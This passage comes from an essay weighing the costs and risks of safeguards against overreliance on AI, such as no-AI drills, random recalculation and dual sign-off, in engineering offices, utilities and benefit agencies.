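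The six engineers would have finished 20 studies with AI, so the drill delays 12, or 1.2% of the year's work. The office can partly make up for the delay by running the same applications through the AI afterwards. Where the answers differ, either the engineers or the AI made a mistake, and the office can learn from it.

A control room would need a different drill, which could use a simulator to take away the AI in the middle of a busy shift and measure how well the operators work without it for the first hour.

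### Whether the safeguards are worth the cost

Safeguards take time that engineers could spend on other work. In the invented office, the studies lost to the drill amount to 36 engineer-days, and the altered studies and outside judges might take another ten. The trainees' manual work and the random recalculations bring the total to 192 days a year, or about 6% of the engineers' time. The office still produces far more than it could without AI. A team of three would find the same programme much harder to staff, and might do better to share both drills and spare engineers with a neighbouring company.

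These practices can also do harm by causing delays. If a new power station waits an extra month for its study, customers may pay more for electricity or the grid may have less in reserve. A drill in which officials write every benefit decision by hand for two weeks could leave people without money, so the agency should use copies of old cases.

Some safeguards cause the accidents they are meant to prevent. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 while operators were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the pumps during a blackout. They had disabled protective systems, and the reactor had a dangerous design. Even a drill that looks safe can be expensive on live equipment. Tami Wilson, finance chief of the South Carolina utility Santee Cooper, said that a one-degree error in a weather forecast can shift demand by about 100 megawatts and that emergency power can cost up to $100,000 an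 hour, according to Utility Dive. If the utility switched off its AI forecast during a cold snap and had to buy emergency power for ten hours, the drill could cost $1 million. The utility would learn nearly as much by having staff make a manual forecast while still acting on the AI's.

People who check an AI's work can also make a good answer worse. An engineer who has to write down her own estimate first may stick with it even when the AI is right. When two people must sign, each may rely on the other to catch mistakes. The office should record what happens when engineers overrule the AI, and drop or change any safeguard that adds more errors than it catches.

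The objection is strongest against applying every safeguard to every task. A department doesn't need a yearly drill for meeting summaries, because a failure would cause only inconvenience. The expense is much easier to justify where a failure could endanger people before staff had time to relearn the work, as in a grid control room. Simulator drills, recalculation of randomly chosen results and tests on past cases are the easiest to defend there, because none interferes with live equipment and each produces a result that managers can compare from year to year.
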